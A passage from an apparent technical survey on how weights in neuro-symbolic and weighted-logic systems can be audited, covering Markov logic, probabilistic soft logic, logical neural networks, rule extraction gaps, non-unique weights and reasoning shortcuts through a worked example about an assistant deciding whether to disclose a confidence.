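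The loss also has a gradient with respect to the truth values, here +1.24 for *h* and −0.93 for *c*. If a neural network computes the predicates and is trained along with the weights, the same label therefore lowers its value for harm and raises its value for breach. Training can then fit the raters' labels by changing what a predicate responds to, while the weights hardly change.

### Markov logic

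Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, attach a weight to each formula of ordinary true-or-false logic. Only the probabilities are soft. A *world* is a complete list of which statements are true, and its probability is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big),$$

where $n_i(x)$ counts the instances of rule *i* that hold in world *x*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. One of their example rules, that smoking causes cancer, happens to have a weight of 1.5. Each further smoker without cancer divides a world's odds by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, all else equal. Two of them divide the odds by 20.

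The disclosure example is a small Markov logic network if its predicates are strictly true or false. One rule is to disclose if that prevents harm, with weight 2.0, and the other is not to disclose if that breaks a confidence, with weight 1.5. When both conditions hold, disclosing satisfies only the first rule and silence only the second, so the probability of disclosure is

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.5}} = 0.62.$$

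The training step also carries over to Markov logic, where the gradient that raises the likelihood of the data is the number of instances of a rule that hold in the data minus the number expected under the model. The rater kept the confidence once and the expected number was 0.38, so the difference is again 0.62.

"All else equal" is a strong condition, though. If only the confidence rule applies, silence has a probability of 0.82 and log odds of exactly 1.5. But when both rules apply, breaking the confidence also satisfies the harm rule, so breaking it multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$ instead of dividing them by $e^{1.5}$. Richardson and Domingos expect rules to share variables in this way in most applications, so that a single weight doesn't correspond to a single probability. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a weight of 1.5 that the assistant keeps 82% of confidences, although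 the probabilities of all the rules together still determine all the weights.

The weight also applies to each instance of the rule. If three friends shared the secret and the rule covers each person whose confidence is at stake, disclosure violates it three times, so the penalty is 4.5 and the probability of disclosure falls to 0.08. Whoever writes the rule decides whether a group's secret counts once or three times, but the weight is 1.5 either way. Notation also matters. Markov logic splits the weight of a compound formula equally among its parts, so an auditor who reads only the parts could underestimate the rule's weight.

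Learning takes a lot of computation when there are many people and relations. Even counting the true instances of one rule can be intractable, and computing the expected number requires inference over all possible worlds. Richardson and Domingos instead maximise an approximation that predicts each statement from the statements that share a rule with it. This is much faster, but can give poor results when an answer depends on a long chain of inferences.

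### Probabilistic soft logic

Probabilistic soft logic, the language that Bach and colleagues describe, allows a rule to be partly broken. The penalty depends on the rule's *distance to satisfaction*. For a rule of the form "if *A* then *B*", this is how far the truth value of *A* exceeds that of *B*, or zero if it doesn't. *Meta-Path-based Probabilistic Soft Logic for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (2023) gives the general formula as

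$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_r \lambda_r\, d_r^{\,p}\Big), \qquad p \in \{1,2\},$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the weight of a rule and $d_r$ its distance to satisfaction. The designer chooses the exponent *p*, and this makes a large difference to the assistant.

Let *x* be the truth value of "disclose", and suppose that both the harm and the confidence are fully at stake. The harm rule is 1 − *x* away from satisfaction and the confidence rule is *x* away. With *p* = 1 the total penalty is

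$$2.0(1-x) + 1.5x = 2.0 - 0.5x,$$

which is lowest at *x* = 1, full disclosure. Raising the confidence weight to 1.99 would change nothing, and raising it to 2.01 would flip the answer to complete silence. With *p* = 2 the penalty is

$$2.0(1-x)^2 + 1.5x^2,$$

which is lowest at *x* = 2.0/3.5 = 0.57.

So the same pair of weights describes either an assistant that always gives in to the heavier rule or one that always compromises. A value of 0.57 might mean that the assistant should hint at the secret, or a programmer might round it up to full disclosure, but it is not a probability. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the best *x* unchanged in both versions, so a weight of 1.5 has meaning here only relative to the other weights.

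Finding the best truth values is a convex problem, so a solver cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the best one. Researchers have used this property to fit rule weights on large databases. In *Differentiable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning on Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2023) combine the rules with a neural network that assigns a truth value to every possible fact, such as that Paris is in Europe. Training alternates between adjusting the network to satisfy the weighted rules and adjusting the weights to fit the network's truth values. A rule's weight rises when the data come closer to satisfying the rule than the model's predictions do.

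After training, Chen and colleagues can score a new fact with the network alone, the rules alone or a mixture. If a moral system used the network alone, the rule weights would have shaped its training but would not be used in its decisions. An auditor could then check every rule weight without learning how the system decides.

### Logical Neural Networks

Riegel and colleagues object that Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic give each rule one weight and ignore its internal structure. In their Logical Neural Networks, each AND or OR is a neuron with a weight on every input. The weighted AND is

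$$f\Big(\beta - \sum_i w_i(1-x_i)\Big),$$

where *f* cuts off the result below 0 and above 1, and the bias β sets how much falsehood the gate tolerates. With all the weights and the bias equal to 1, this is the ordinary Łukasiewicz AND.

Suppose the assistant's rule is to disclose if that prevents harm AND breaks no confidence, with weights 2.0 and 1.5 and a bias of 1. If disclosure is certain to prevent harm and "breaks a confidence" has a truth value of 0.2, the conclusion is 1 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. At a truth value of two thirds or more, the conclusion is 0, so the confidence condition acts as a veto that no amount of prevented harm can outweigh. With a bias of 2, the same weight would not produce a veto, because a fully broken confidence would lower the conclusion only to 0.5.

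In an AND gate, raising the weight on harm makes the requirement stricter, whereas in the original example it makes disclosure more likely. If "prevents harm" is 0.9 true and no confidence is at stake, a weight of 2.0 gives a conclusion of 0.8, while a weight of 4.0 gives 0.6. Someone who doubled the weight to make the assistant take harm more seriously would get an assistant that discloses less often.

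OR gates work the other way round, because their weights scale how much each true input contributes to the conclusion. An auditor has to know which kind of gate a weight belongs to before they can even tell whether a larger value favours disclosure.

Training can also change a gate's logic. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024) describes a gate that starts as "cold AND rainy" and learns to ignore the rain. That is useful, but a gate with a zero weight is no longer a true AND, since its output can be true when rain is false. Constraints on the weights can keep gates close to their logical meaning. Graf and Emami, who applied such methods to controlling home heating and cooling, conclude that systems become less interpretable as they become easier to train.

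Logical Neural Networks keep a lower and an upper bound on each truth value instead of a single number, which would suit moral cases well. If the assistant doesn't know whether someone expected secrecy, "breaks a confidence" has bounds of 0 and 1, whereas a single value of 0.5 could also mean that secrecy was half expected. When a lower bound exceeds an upper bound, the rules and facts contradict each other, and the training loss penalises this.

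### Weights on candidate rules

The system of Evans and Grefenstette, differentiable inductive logic programming, doesn't start with a fixed list of rules. A program generates many candidates, and training puts a weight on each pair of candidates that could together define the target. A softmax function then turns the weights into probabilities:

$$P(\text{candidate } j) = \frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}.$$

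In each inference step, the system applies all candidates and averages their conclusions, weighted by these probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy between the final conclusion and the label, and gradient descent shifts weight towards the candidates that would have given the right answer.

A weight here has meaning only relative to the weights of the other candidates. A weight of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.63 against two candidates with weights of 0.5 and 0, but only 0.04 against 99 candidates with weights of 0. The probability measures how far training has settled on one definition of "should disclose" over another, not moral importance. Once training has settled completely, the chosen rules have a combined probability near 1. The numbers can't show that preventing harm counts for more than keeping a confidence, so any such priority has to appear in the wording of the rules.

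Neural Logic Networks are different from Logical Neural Networks. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) give each input a weight between −1 and 1. In an AND gate, a weight of 0.9 means a 90% probability that the input is a necessary condition, and −0.9 means a 90% probability that its absence is necessary. They also describe a design from the 1990s in which an AND gate included inputs with a weight of 0 and ignored inputs with a weight of 1, so anyone who assumed that larger weights mean more influence would have read them backwards.

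The table sets out what an auditor could conclude from a weight of 1.5 on keeping confidences.

| Formalism | Meaning of 1.5 | What an auditor may say |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log odds, as in the disclosure example | A fully broken confidence lowers the log odds of disclosure by 1.5 | A broken confidence counts three quarters as much as a prevented harm with weight 2.0 |
| Markov logic | One more violation divides a world's odds by 4.5, all else equal | What each violation costs, given how the rule counts violations |
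| Probabilistic soft logic | The penalty is 1.5 times the distance to satisfaction, or its square | How the rule compares with other rules, given the exponent |
| Logical Neural Networks, AND gate with bias 1 | Each 0.1 of breach removes 0.15 from the conclusion, down to 0 | How strict the condition is, but not what could outweigh it |
| Differentiable inductive logic programming | A candidate's score before comparison with its rivals | Which rules training favours, but not how much they matter |
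| Neural Logic Networks | Not a possible value | For a value within the range, how likely the condition is to be part of the rule |

Only the first three rows describe anything like the weight of a moral reason in Ross's sense, and for two of them the reader needs an extra fact to interpret the number.

### Learning the rules as well

Fitting weights to given rules is much easier than finding the rules. In Markov logic with complete data, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so any sensible optimiser will reach the best fit. Richardson and Domingos tested this approach on a database about their own university department. Four volunteers wrote 96 formulas, including rules such as "students are not professors". The formulas contradicted one another, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Weighted rules can tolerate contradictions because a violated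 rule only makes a world less probable. Ethicists who disagree could likewise each write rules and let the data set the weights, and an auditor would then know where every rule came from.

If no one supplies the rules, the learner has to choose from a vast number of possible rules. Most systems limit the choice with a *template*, a pattern that rules must follow. In Evans and Grefenstette's system, every rule has exactly two conditions and every predicate has exactly two rules. Ten predicates about an action then give 55 possible rules, counting those that repeat a condition, and 55 × 55 = 3,025 weights. With 20 predicates there are 44,100 weights, before allowing for relations between people.

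These limits restrict which moral rules the system can learn. To save memory, Evans and Grefenstette allow a predicate to relate at most two things, so "Anna told Ben about the debt", which relates three, needs rewriting. They also leave out negation, so the system can learn a rule with "unless the person has agreed" only if a designer adds "has not agreed" as a separate predicate. Longer rules require the system to invent intermediate predicates, which have no names until a person works out what they stand for.

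A template can contain much of the solution before training begins. Evans and Grefenstette designed templates for each task, and 92.5% of their runs on a list-length task reached a low loss. When Purgał and colleagues gave the same method a generic template, no runs did. A designer who supplies a moral template with the right number of conditions and exceptions likewise gives the system a good deal of information about the answer.

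Purgał and colleagues reduced memory use by giving a weight to each condition in a rule rather than to each pair of rules. This let them use 150 templates at once, most of them for invented predicates. On recognising numbers divisible by three, the share of runs that found a correct solution rose from 0% to 91%. But it fell from 100% to 30% on learning "less than or equal to", where the older method could search everything at once.

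Extra predicates help the search even when the solution doesn't need them. For divisibility by six, 0.11% of 10,000 runs with five templates produced a fully correct program, compared with 60% of 100 runs with 50 templates. But adding predicates makes the audit harder, because the solution may use several unnamed ones. Some programs were also correct only while their logic was soft.

Designers usually want *sparsity*, meaning that most weights are zero and the remaining rules are short enough to read. A common method is to add a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight, but this can remove moral considerations that rarely arise. If the penalty is 0.01 times each weight, and "the secrecy protects an abuser" is true in only one of 1,000 training cases, that case can change the average loss by at most 0.001 per unit of weight. This is less than the penalty, so the best weight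 is exactly zero, however clear the raters' verdict on the abuse case. A reader of the finished rules would see no sign that the consideration had ever been a candidate.

### Learning rules from noisy labels

Classical inductive logic programming handles mislabelled cases poorly, because a single wrong verdict can rule out the intended answer. Gradient descent can tolerate some wrong labels because it only has to reduce the average error. Evans and Grefenstette report reasonable performance with up to 20% of labels wrong.

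The more recent ANDRE uses no templates. It gives each predicate in each rule three probabilities, one that the rule includes it, one that the rule includes its negation and one that the rule leaves it out. With ten predicates, one rule can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 forms. Additional loss terms push each choice towards certainty and discourage duplicate rules. Sharifi and colleagues increase the pressure towards certainty gradually, because too much early on can lock in a poor choice.

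ANDRE was tested on rules written for the purpose, such as "not *b*₁ and *b*₉", with randomly generated truth values for the predicates. Each case was labelled by the rules, and then a share of the labels was flipped at random. The table shows when ANDRE and an earlier differentiable learner, DFORL, recovered the original rules.

| Target | Training cases | ANDRE succeeded at | ANDRE failed at | DFORL succeeded at |
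|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 200 | 10%, 20% and 25% noise | 30% | 10% |
| Two rules | 500 | 5%, 15% and 25% | 35% and 45% | None |
| Three rules | 1,000 | 5%, 10% and 15% | 20% and 25% | None |

ANDRE succeeded in 9 of 14 settings and DFORL in 1. ANDRE tolerated less noise as the number of rules grew, even with more data. This matters for morality because a system of three moral rules, each with two or three conditions, would be very modest.

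Test accuracy was a poor guide to whether ANDRE had learned the right rules. Its accuracy was 0.71 both with one rule and 25% noise, where it learned the right rule, and with three rules and 20% noise, where it learned the wrong ones. In a moral application nobody would have the original rules to compare against, so the two results would look equally good.

A separate test on geographical data showed that a wrong rule can score almost as well as a correct one. ANDRE extracted the rule that place A lies within place B if A lies within a place C that lies within B. This is correct, and its accuracy on held-out cases was 0.9930. ANDRE also extracted the rule that A lies within B if both border C. That would put France inside Austria, since both border Germany, yet its accuracy was 0.9928. It probably scored so well because most pairs of places are not one inside the other. Because the rules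 are readable, anyone who knows a little geography can reject the second one on sight, but wrong moral rules are not always so easy to reject.

The noise in these experiments was also likely easier to handle than human error. Random flips favour no particular rule, so they tend to cancel out over enough cases. But raters often err in the same direction, as LMArena users did when they tended to vote against refusals, and tolerance of random noise does not protect against a shared bias.

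## Extracting readable rules and testing whether the weights are unique

A trained learner makes decisions using dozens or thousands of soft weights, but an ethics committee would read a short list of rules that a program extracted from those weights. Experiments on family trees, sudoku and game boards suggest that the list may not match the learner's decisions and that another training run may produce a different list. The experiments also show where these differences come from and how to avoid some of them.

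### What thresholding leaves out

The usual way to get a readable list is thresholding. A program keeps every rule or condition whose weight exceeds a cut-off, deletes the rest and runs what remains as ordinary true-or-false logic. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes two ways this can change decisions. One, the *selection gap*, comes from deleting options that contributed to the soft result. If a learned condition is a blend of 60% "breaks a confidence" and 40% "damages trust", a cut-off of 0.5 keeps only the first, and damage to trust no longer affects the condition.

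The *computation gap* comes from running the surviving rules on rounded values. In the disclosure example, rounding 0.7 up to 1 changed the decision. This gap disappears if every input is strictly true or false. Even then, according to the paper, choosing the highest-weighted option in each place may not give the best discrete program, because training tuned the options as a blend.

The performance lost when a network is made discrete varies widely between tasks, so a small loss on one task is little evidence of a small loss on another. Logic gate networks, called DLN in the game-board comparison, learn which logical operation to apply at each node. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that making them discrete reduces performance very little on images of handwritten digits and similar datasets. On the game boards in *Logic of Hypotheses*, making the same kind of network discrete lowered its F1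 score from 0.96 to 0.37. The F1 score penalises both false alarms and misses, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

In *GLIDR*, Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025) measured the loss for a learner that predicts missing facts in a database, such as who is whose aunt. A GLIDR rule has a fixed set of slots, each holding a probability distribution over all the available predicates. In soft mode, a slot computes a weighted average of the predicates, so the rule mixes many logical rules and generally matches none exactly. In hard mode, every weight is 0 or 1 and a person can read the rule. To convert a soft rule to a hard one, the researchers took the most probable predicates in each slot until they accounted for 25% of the probability, and joined them with OR.

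The table shows how often the correct answer came first in the ranking, averaged over ten training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Dataset | Soft mode | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family (western kinship terms) | 93.2% (0.7) | 68.4% (4.8) |
| Kinships (Alyawarra kinship terms) | 73.5% (1.1) | 61.7% (1.5) |
| UMLS (biomedical terms) | 87.8% (0.6) | 71.2% (2.8) |

On Kinships and UMLS, the extracted rules still beat every other purely rule-based learner in the comparison. Part of the loss may also come from ties, since hard rules give many candidates the same score and the evaluation breaks ties at random. But the Family results are a reason for caution, because ten runs that were almost indistinguishable as soft models produced rule sets of clearly different quality.

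Auditors can also misread an extracted rule if they don't consider its conditions together. One rule makes X the niece of Y if X is the niece of some third person, Y is X's aunt or uncle, and Y is that third person's brother. Despite the words "aunt or uncle", the rule never applies to aunts, because an aunt is nobody's brother. Johnson and colleagues think the model learned a compromise between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts. A moral rule that mentions friends and colleagues could likewise contain another condition that no colleague meets.

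A high weight can also be a by-product of how a learner stores its numbers. *DRUM* (2019) reports that an earlier system, Neural LP, gave high confidence to the rule that if B is A's brother, B is A's son. For rules of the maximum length, Neural LP's compressed storage forces the second-ranked rule to share a condition with the top one. The false rule apparently rose in the ranking because it shared "brother" with the best rule, so an auditor would be wrong to treat its confidence as evidence from the data.

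### Rules that raw weights do not show

SATNet is a differentiable solver that learns constraints from solved examples. Its weights form a matrix *S*, with a row for each clause and a column for each variable. If every entry were 1, −1 or 0, a person could read each row as a clause. A 1 would mean that the clause includes the variable, a −1 that it includes the variable's negation, and a 0 that it leaves the variable out. Training produces other numbers, so the obvious way to get readable clauses is to round them.

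Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, tried this on four-by-four sudoku. The trained system solved 99.89% of the test puzzles. They then rounded *S* at every possible threshold and gave the resulting clauses to an exact solver, which solved none of the test puzzles at any threshold. When they wrote the true rules of sudoku into *S* by hand, SATNet solved only 53.95% of the puzzles.

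The explanation is that SATNet's calculations depend on *S* only through the product

$$C = S^{\mathsf T} S,$$

which says, for each pair of variables, how strongly the solver prefers them to be equal or different. If *Q* is any rotation, then $(QS)^{\mathsf T}(QS) = S^{\mathsf T}S$, so infinitely many different matrices give exactly the same behaviour. Training has no reason to find one with entries near 1, −1 and 0. For some rules, no such matrix would work anyway. When Li and colleagues wrote down the correct clauses for parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), every off-diagonal entry of *C* was zero, which left the solver with no preferences at all.

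Li and colleagues therefore read *C* instead, turning each entry into a weighted clause that rewards two variables for being equal or for being different. An exact solver using these clauses solved every test puzzle. The researchers then compared the meaning of the clauses with that of the human-written rules and confirmed that both give the same solution to every puzzle that has only one. About 85,000 such puzzles have the fewest possible clues.

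This is a real success, but it would still worry an auditor. The decoded rules solved puzzles that SATNet itself got wrong, because SATNet searches only approximately for the best solution. The rules describe the solutions that score best under the weights, and the system doesn't always find them. A moral system decoded this way could look better in an audit than it performs in use, unless its owners deployed the decoded rules in its place.

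The other worry is that explicit rules can be too long to check. In the paper's illustration for four-by-four sudoku, the decoded formula has 2,977 clauses, against 320 in the human version. For ordinary nine-by-nine sudoku, where SATNet solved 88.3% of puzzles, the formula had hundreds of thousands of clauses. Two solvers ran for hours without verifying it or finding a counterexample. Li and colleagues could show only that, for each puzzle SATNet got wrong, the decoded rules scored the correct answer higher than SATNet's.

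### Searching for discrete formulas directly

If extraction loses so much, a learner could search among discrete formulas from the start. *Logic of Hypotheses* does this with a *choice operator*, written as square brackets around a list of options. The expression

[prevents harm, somebody asks] AND [breaks no confidence, has agreed]

stands for four possible rules, and training chooses one option from each pair of brackets. Each option has a score. The system finds the midpoint between the two highest scores, subtracts it from all of them and applies a sigmoid. Scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5 become weights of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.18, so exactly one weight is above 0.5 and there is never any doubt about which option a program should extract.

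The system removes the remaining danger, the computation gap, by using the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR. With these operators, rounding the inputs and then applying a formula gives the same result as applying the formula and then rounding, for every input and at every point in training. For inputs of 0.7 and 0.6, the minimum is 0.6, which rounds to true and so matches true AND true, whereas the product, 0.42, would round to false. Training with the minimum tends to get stuck in poor solutions, so the system adds random noise to the scores at each step.

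On 12 standard tabular datasets, the method reached an average F1 of 0.85. A competing learner based on products scored 0.87 as a soft model and 0.84 after extraction, and an ordinary neural network scored 0.89. *Logic of Hypotheses* did worst on datasets with many possible answers, such as the 26 letters.

The game boards were a harder test. Each was a noughts-and-crosses grid in which images of handwritten digits stood for X, O and blank, and the only label was whether X had won. In its better configuration, the system scored 0.97 on the images, and its extracted formulas scored 0.99. The formulas probably scored higher because the researchers evaluated them on named symbols, which avoided digit-recognition errors.

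The method can also start from rules that people propose. In a synthetic task about wildfire risk, the researchers mixed the three true rules with 12 plausible but wrong ones and let training select a subset. Over 20 runs, the method outperformed a version of Evans and Grefenstette's learner that they had adapted for the purpose. Ethicists could submit competing moral rules in the same way.

But extraction leaves no weights, so a committee could not learn how far preventing harm outweighs keeping a confidence. The minimum and maximum also cannot add up reasons, so ten weak reasons joined by OR count for no more than the strongest one. A harm of 0.51 has the same effect as a harm of 0.99. The guarantee of a faithful extraction therefore rules out the kind of weighing that Ross's duties seem to require, and the tabular benchmarks don't measure this loss.

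It also does not make the result unique. The better configuration found the exact formula for noughts and crosses in 4 of 30 runs. The other runs ended with formulas that were nearly as accurate but not fully correct.

### Many rule sets, one meaning

Two different rule sets can agree on every case. In *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens in a small example. Their data cover 15 families of Renaissance Florence and 20 marriage ties between them. The Medici start out marked, and a rule can pass the mark along a tie from one family to another. With one rule for each direction of each tie, a learner can switch 40 rules on or off, giving 2⁴⁰ possible rule sets, or about 1.1 trillion.

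The *meaning* of a rule set is the set of families that end up marked. There are only 4,104 meanings. Suppose the marked families are the Medici, the Salviati and the Pazzi. The rules from Medici to Salviati and from Salviati to Pazzi must be on, and any rule that would carry the mark to a fourth family must be off. The remaining rules make no difference, because they either lead back to a family that already has the mark or start from one that never receives it.

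The researchers then trained a learner with one soft weight per rule. If $\sigma(w)$ is the soft value of the rule from family *u* to family *v*, and $x_u$ is how far *u* is marked, the learner repeatedly computes

$$x_v = 1 - \prod_{u \to v}\big(1 - \sigma(w_{uv})\,x_u\big).$$

This is the product version of OR, so several rules can jointly support the same conclusion. The learner is similar to Evans and Grefenstette's system but simpler. It keeps the soft weights and soft inference but has no rule templates and doesn't search over different kinds of program.

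For each of 20 target meanings, Tiwari and colleagues trained the learner 30 times from different random weights, with correct labels for every family. The learner recovered the right meaning in 99.8% of the 600 runs, but the 30 runs for each target produced 29 different rule sets on average. An auditor who compared only the rule sets would conclude that training was unstable, even though the results almost always agreed. Each target had between 2 million and 2 billion rule sets that fitted equally well, so the data could not have identified a single one.

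The extracted programs were also perfect with clean labels and 150 examples, but they made mistakes when there was noise. The table shows the share of families that each version got wrong, averaged over 40 runs. The last column is for the single meaning with the fewest mistakes on the noisy data.

| Labels flipped | Examples | Soft predictions | Extracted program | Best single meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
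| 10% | 150 | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 150 | 1.6% | 13.8% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 300 | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 300 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

With 300 examples, the soft model made no mistakes at either noise level, but the program extracted from it was still wrong about one family in twenty. The errors come from parallel rules. Suppose the assistant has two rules for recognising a confidence, one for things said in private and one for things the speaker asked it not to repeat, and training gives each a soft value of 0.4. When both apply, the soft model computes 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 and recognises the confidence. Thresholding is applied to each rule separately, and 0.4 is too low to keep either one. The readable program therefore has no rule protecting this secret, although the system does protect it.

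The errors fit this account. Over the 80 noisy runs with 150 examples, the extracted programs missed 84 families that should have had the mark and wrongly marked only 3. In a third of the misses, at least two rules with values between 0.15 and 0.5 led to the family. Some of the other misses may result from earlier ones, because missing a family also cuts off every family that the mark reaches through it.

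The gap in error between the extracted program and the soft model nearly disappears when the concepts form a tree. Tiwari and colleagues repeated the experiment on a taxonomy of 366 kinds of carnivore, in which each concept has one parent and exactly one rule leading to it. The extracted program's error was never more than 0.6 percentage points above the soft model's. The tree still has far more rule sets than distinct meanings, because any rule below an excluded concept has no effect. Extraction therefore loses accuracy when several rules share the evidence for one conclusion, and redundancy alone does not harm it.

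The percentages don't measure how large the gap would be in a moral system, because the task concerns marriages and the learner is simplified. The mechanism is more likely to apply to one, since it requires only that several rules share a conclusion. Moral rule sets usually contain such rules. For example, a promise, a professional duty and a person's privacy can all be reasons to keep the same secret.

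Choosing the best single meaning avoids the problem but requires searching the meanings, which is easy with 4,104 of them. A less demanding option might be the method in *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022), which extracts rules at 21 cut-offs from 0 to 1. It keeps the rules with high precision, which measures how often a rule's conclusion is true when its conditions are met. The method would still extract two good rules with weights of 0.4 at the cut-offs below 0.4, although the paper did not test it on this failure.

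### Two considerations that always occur together

In the Florentine experiment, the meaning was identifiable and the rule set wasn't. The same thing happens to numerical weights when two predicates always occur together. Suppose that the assistant has a third predicate, "damages trust", and that in every training case it is true exactly when "breaks a confidence" is. With *c* and *t* as their truth values, the score for disclosure is

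$$2.0\,h - w_c\,c - w_t\,t = 2.0\,h - (w_c + w_t)\,c \quad\text{whenever } t = c.$$

The training loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. If a total of 1.5 fits the data best, each training case has the same probability under the splits (1.5, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1.5). The splits give different predictions only for cases in which one predicate is true without the other. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) treats predicate meanings as identifiable if the true ones are the only maximum of the likelihood. By that standard, only the total of the two weights is identifiable here.

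The starting weights determine how training splits the total weight between predicates with equal values, because these predicates get equal updates and the difference between their weights never changes. Starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1.0, so each rises by 0.25 to reach a total of 1.5, and training ends at 1.15 and 0.35. Starting from 0.1 and 0.9 instead gives 0.35 and 1.15. A designer who always starts both weights at zero will get 0.75 and 0.75 every time, and could mistake that consistency for a stable finding when it comes from the starting point.

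The standard response is regularisation, which penalises large weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights is 2.25 for either uneven split and 1.125 for the even one, so it selects the even split. A penalty on their absolute values is 1.5 for all three, so it leaves them tied, though it rules out solutions with larger weights, such as (3, −1.5). Both penalties also slightly reduce the total weight.

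So a squared penalty determines which weights appear in the report, but not whether raters objected to the broken confidence or to the damaged trust, because no label in the data distinguishes the two. The reported weights also depend on how the designer scaled the predicates. If labellers record damage to trust as 0.5 instead of 1 in all the same cases, the squared penalty now gives weights of 1.2 for the broken confidence and 0.6 for the damage to trust, which contribute 1.2 and 0.3 to the score. The broken confidence then appears to count four times as much as the damage to trust, although nobody's moral views have changed.

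New cases can settle how the weight is split. Raters could judge a lie that involves no secret, and a disclosure that the person who confided will never discover, which breaks a confidence but arguably leaves trust intact. A designer would learn more about the split from a few dozen such judgements than from another 10,000 ordinary cases.

Most real predicates overlap heavily without coinciding. If 2 cases in 1,000 separate the confidence predicate from the trust predicate, the data may determine a single pair of weights, which every restart will then find. But the way the total weight is divided between the two predicates depends on just two labels, and one careless rater could have reversed it. Resampling the data can reveal this dependence, which restarts can't. If an auditor draws 1,000 cases at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, about 14% of such samples will contain neither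 of the two cases. When the model is retrained on the resampled data, the two weights will vary widely from sample to sample while their total stays about the same.

### A checking procedure

An auditor with access to the training data could test extraction and uniqueness in five steps:

1. Train the system about 30 times from widely spread starting weights.
2. Train it again on resampled data, with the same settings.
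3. Extract a program from each run and compare the programs by their decisions, ignoring their wording.
4. Measure how often each extracted program agrees with the soft model that it came from.
5. Report a range for each weight, along with any sums or differences that stay fixed while the individual weights vary.

The third step is easy for small rule sets. Ten true-or-false predicates allow only 1,024 cases, so a program can run two rule sets on all of them and list every disagreement. With soft truth values or relations between people, the auditor has to sample cases and should include combinations that are rare in the training data, where rule sets that fit the same data are most likely to differ.

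The fourth step measures faithfulness, or how often the extracted program agrees with the soft model. Work on rule extraction usually calls this fidelity. It has to be measured separately from accuracy, because if the model and the program are each right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, they may agree on every case or disagree on as many as 20%. *NN2Rules* (2022), a method for turning a neural network into a list of rules, achieves 100% fidelity by decomposing the network completely. Its first few rules capture most of the fidelity, so a short list can be a good summary. The cases that the short list gets wrong still need to be examined, and an auditor should count duties the extraction dropped separately from duties it added. In the Florentine data, nearly all the errors were omissions, which the overall error of 5.4% would not have shown.

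*XLOG* (2026), which describes an engine for combining logic with neural networks, includes further tests that an extracted rule must pass. On one route, a rule must derive every positive training example and no negative one, which is too strict for moral data because no rule set can satisfy raters who contradict each other. A more useful test here is whether a candidate rule generalises better than candidates do when the labels are shuffled at random. The shuffled results show how good a rule could look by chance.

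For the assistant with three predicates, the final report might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Quantity | Range over all runs |
|---|---|
| Weight of "prevents harm" | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Weight of "breaks a confidence" | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| Weight of "damages trust" | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| Sum of the last two weights | 1.45 to 1.55 |
| Agreement between extracted program and soft model | 93% to 97% |

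An ethics committee could approve or reject the total of about 1.5 with some confidence that it reflects the data. It would have no basis for approving a weight of 0.75 on keeping confidences, even if the deployed system uses that number. In 3% to 7% of cases, the rules the committee reads would also give a different answer from the assistant.

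## Checking that the predicates mean what their names say

Tests of faithfulness and uniqueness take a system's truth values as given, so an auditor has to examine the messages or images those values were computed from to learn what the predicates mean.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Systems that combine a neural network with logic usually have two parts. In the driving example of *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a network looks at a dashcam image and gives each predicate a probability, such as 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. A symbolic part then applies the rule that the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the two probabilities are independent, the car stops with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

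Concept bottleneck models have the same structure, though this research usually calls predicates "concepts". A simple, readable layer, often a weighted sum, computes each decision only from the concepts. The preference models of Laguna and colleagues are concept bottleneck models with ten named concepts.

Labelling every predicate in every image is expensive, so developers often label only the decision. Suppose an image labelled "stop" shows a pedestrian but no red light. With *p* and *r* as the probabilities of a pedestrian and a red light, the model predicts stopping with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If *p* and *r* start out equal, raising either one improves the prediction by the same amount, so training on this label doesn't favour raising *p* over *r*. A network that predicts a red light whenever it detects either one will get every training decision right. This is called a reasoning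 shortcut, where the decisions are correct and follow the rules but the predicates have the wrong meaning.

More data of the same kind would not help. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents a theorem about networks flexible enough to learn any predicate. If even one decision in the data is compatible with several combinations of predicate values, some such network makes no errors on decisions but arbitrarily large errors on predicates. In the driving example, only one of the eight combinations of the three predicates (green light, red light and pedestrian) lets the car go, so "stop" is compatible with the other seven.

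The shortcut becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose engineers add a rule that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. The network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, and the car drives on. Even a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not reveal the fault, because it would apply to the predicate named "pedestrian" and not to actual people.

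### When training can change the rules too

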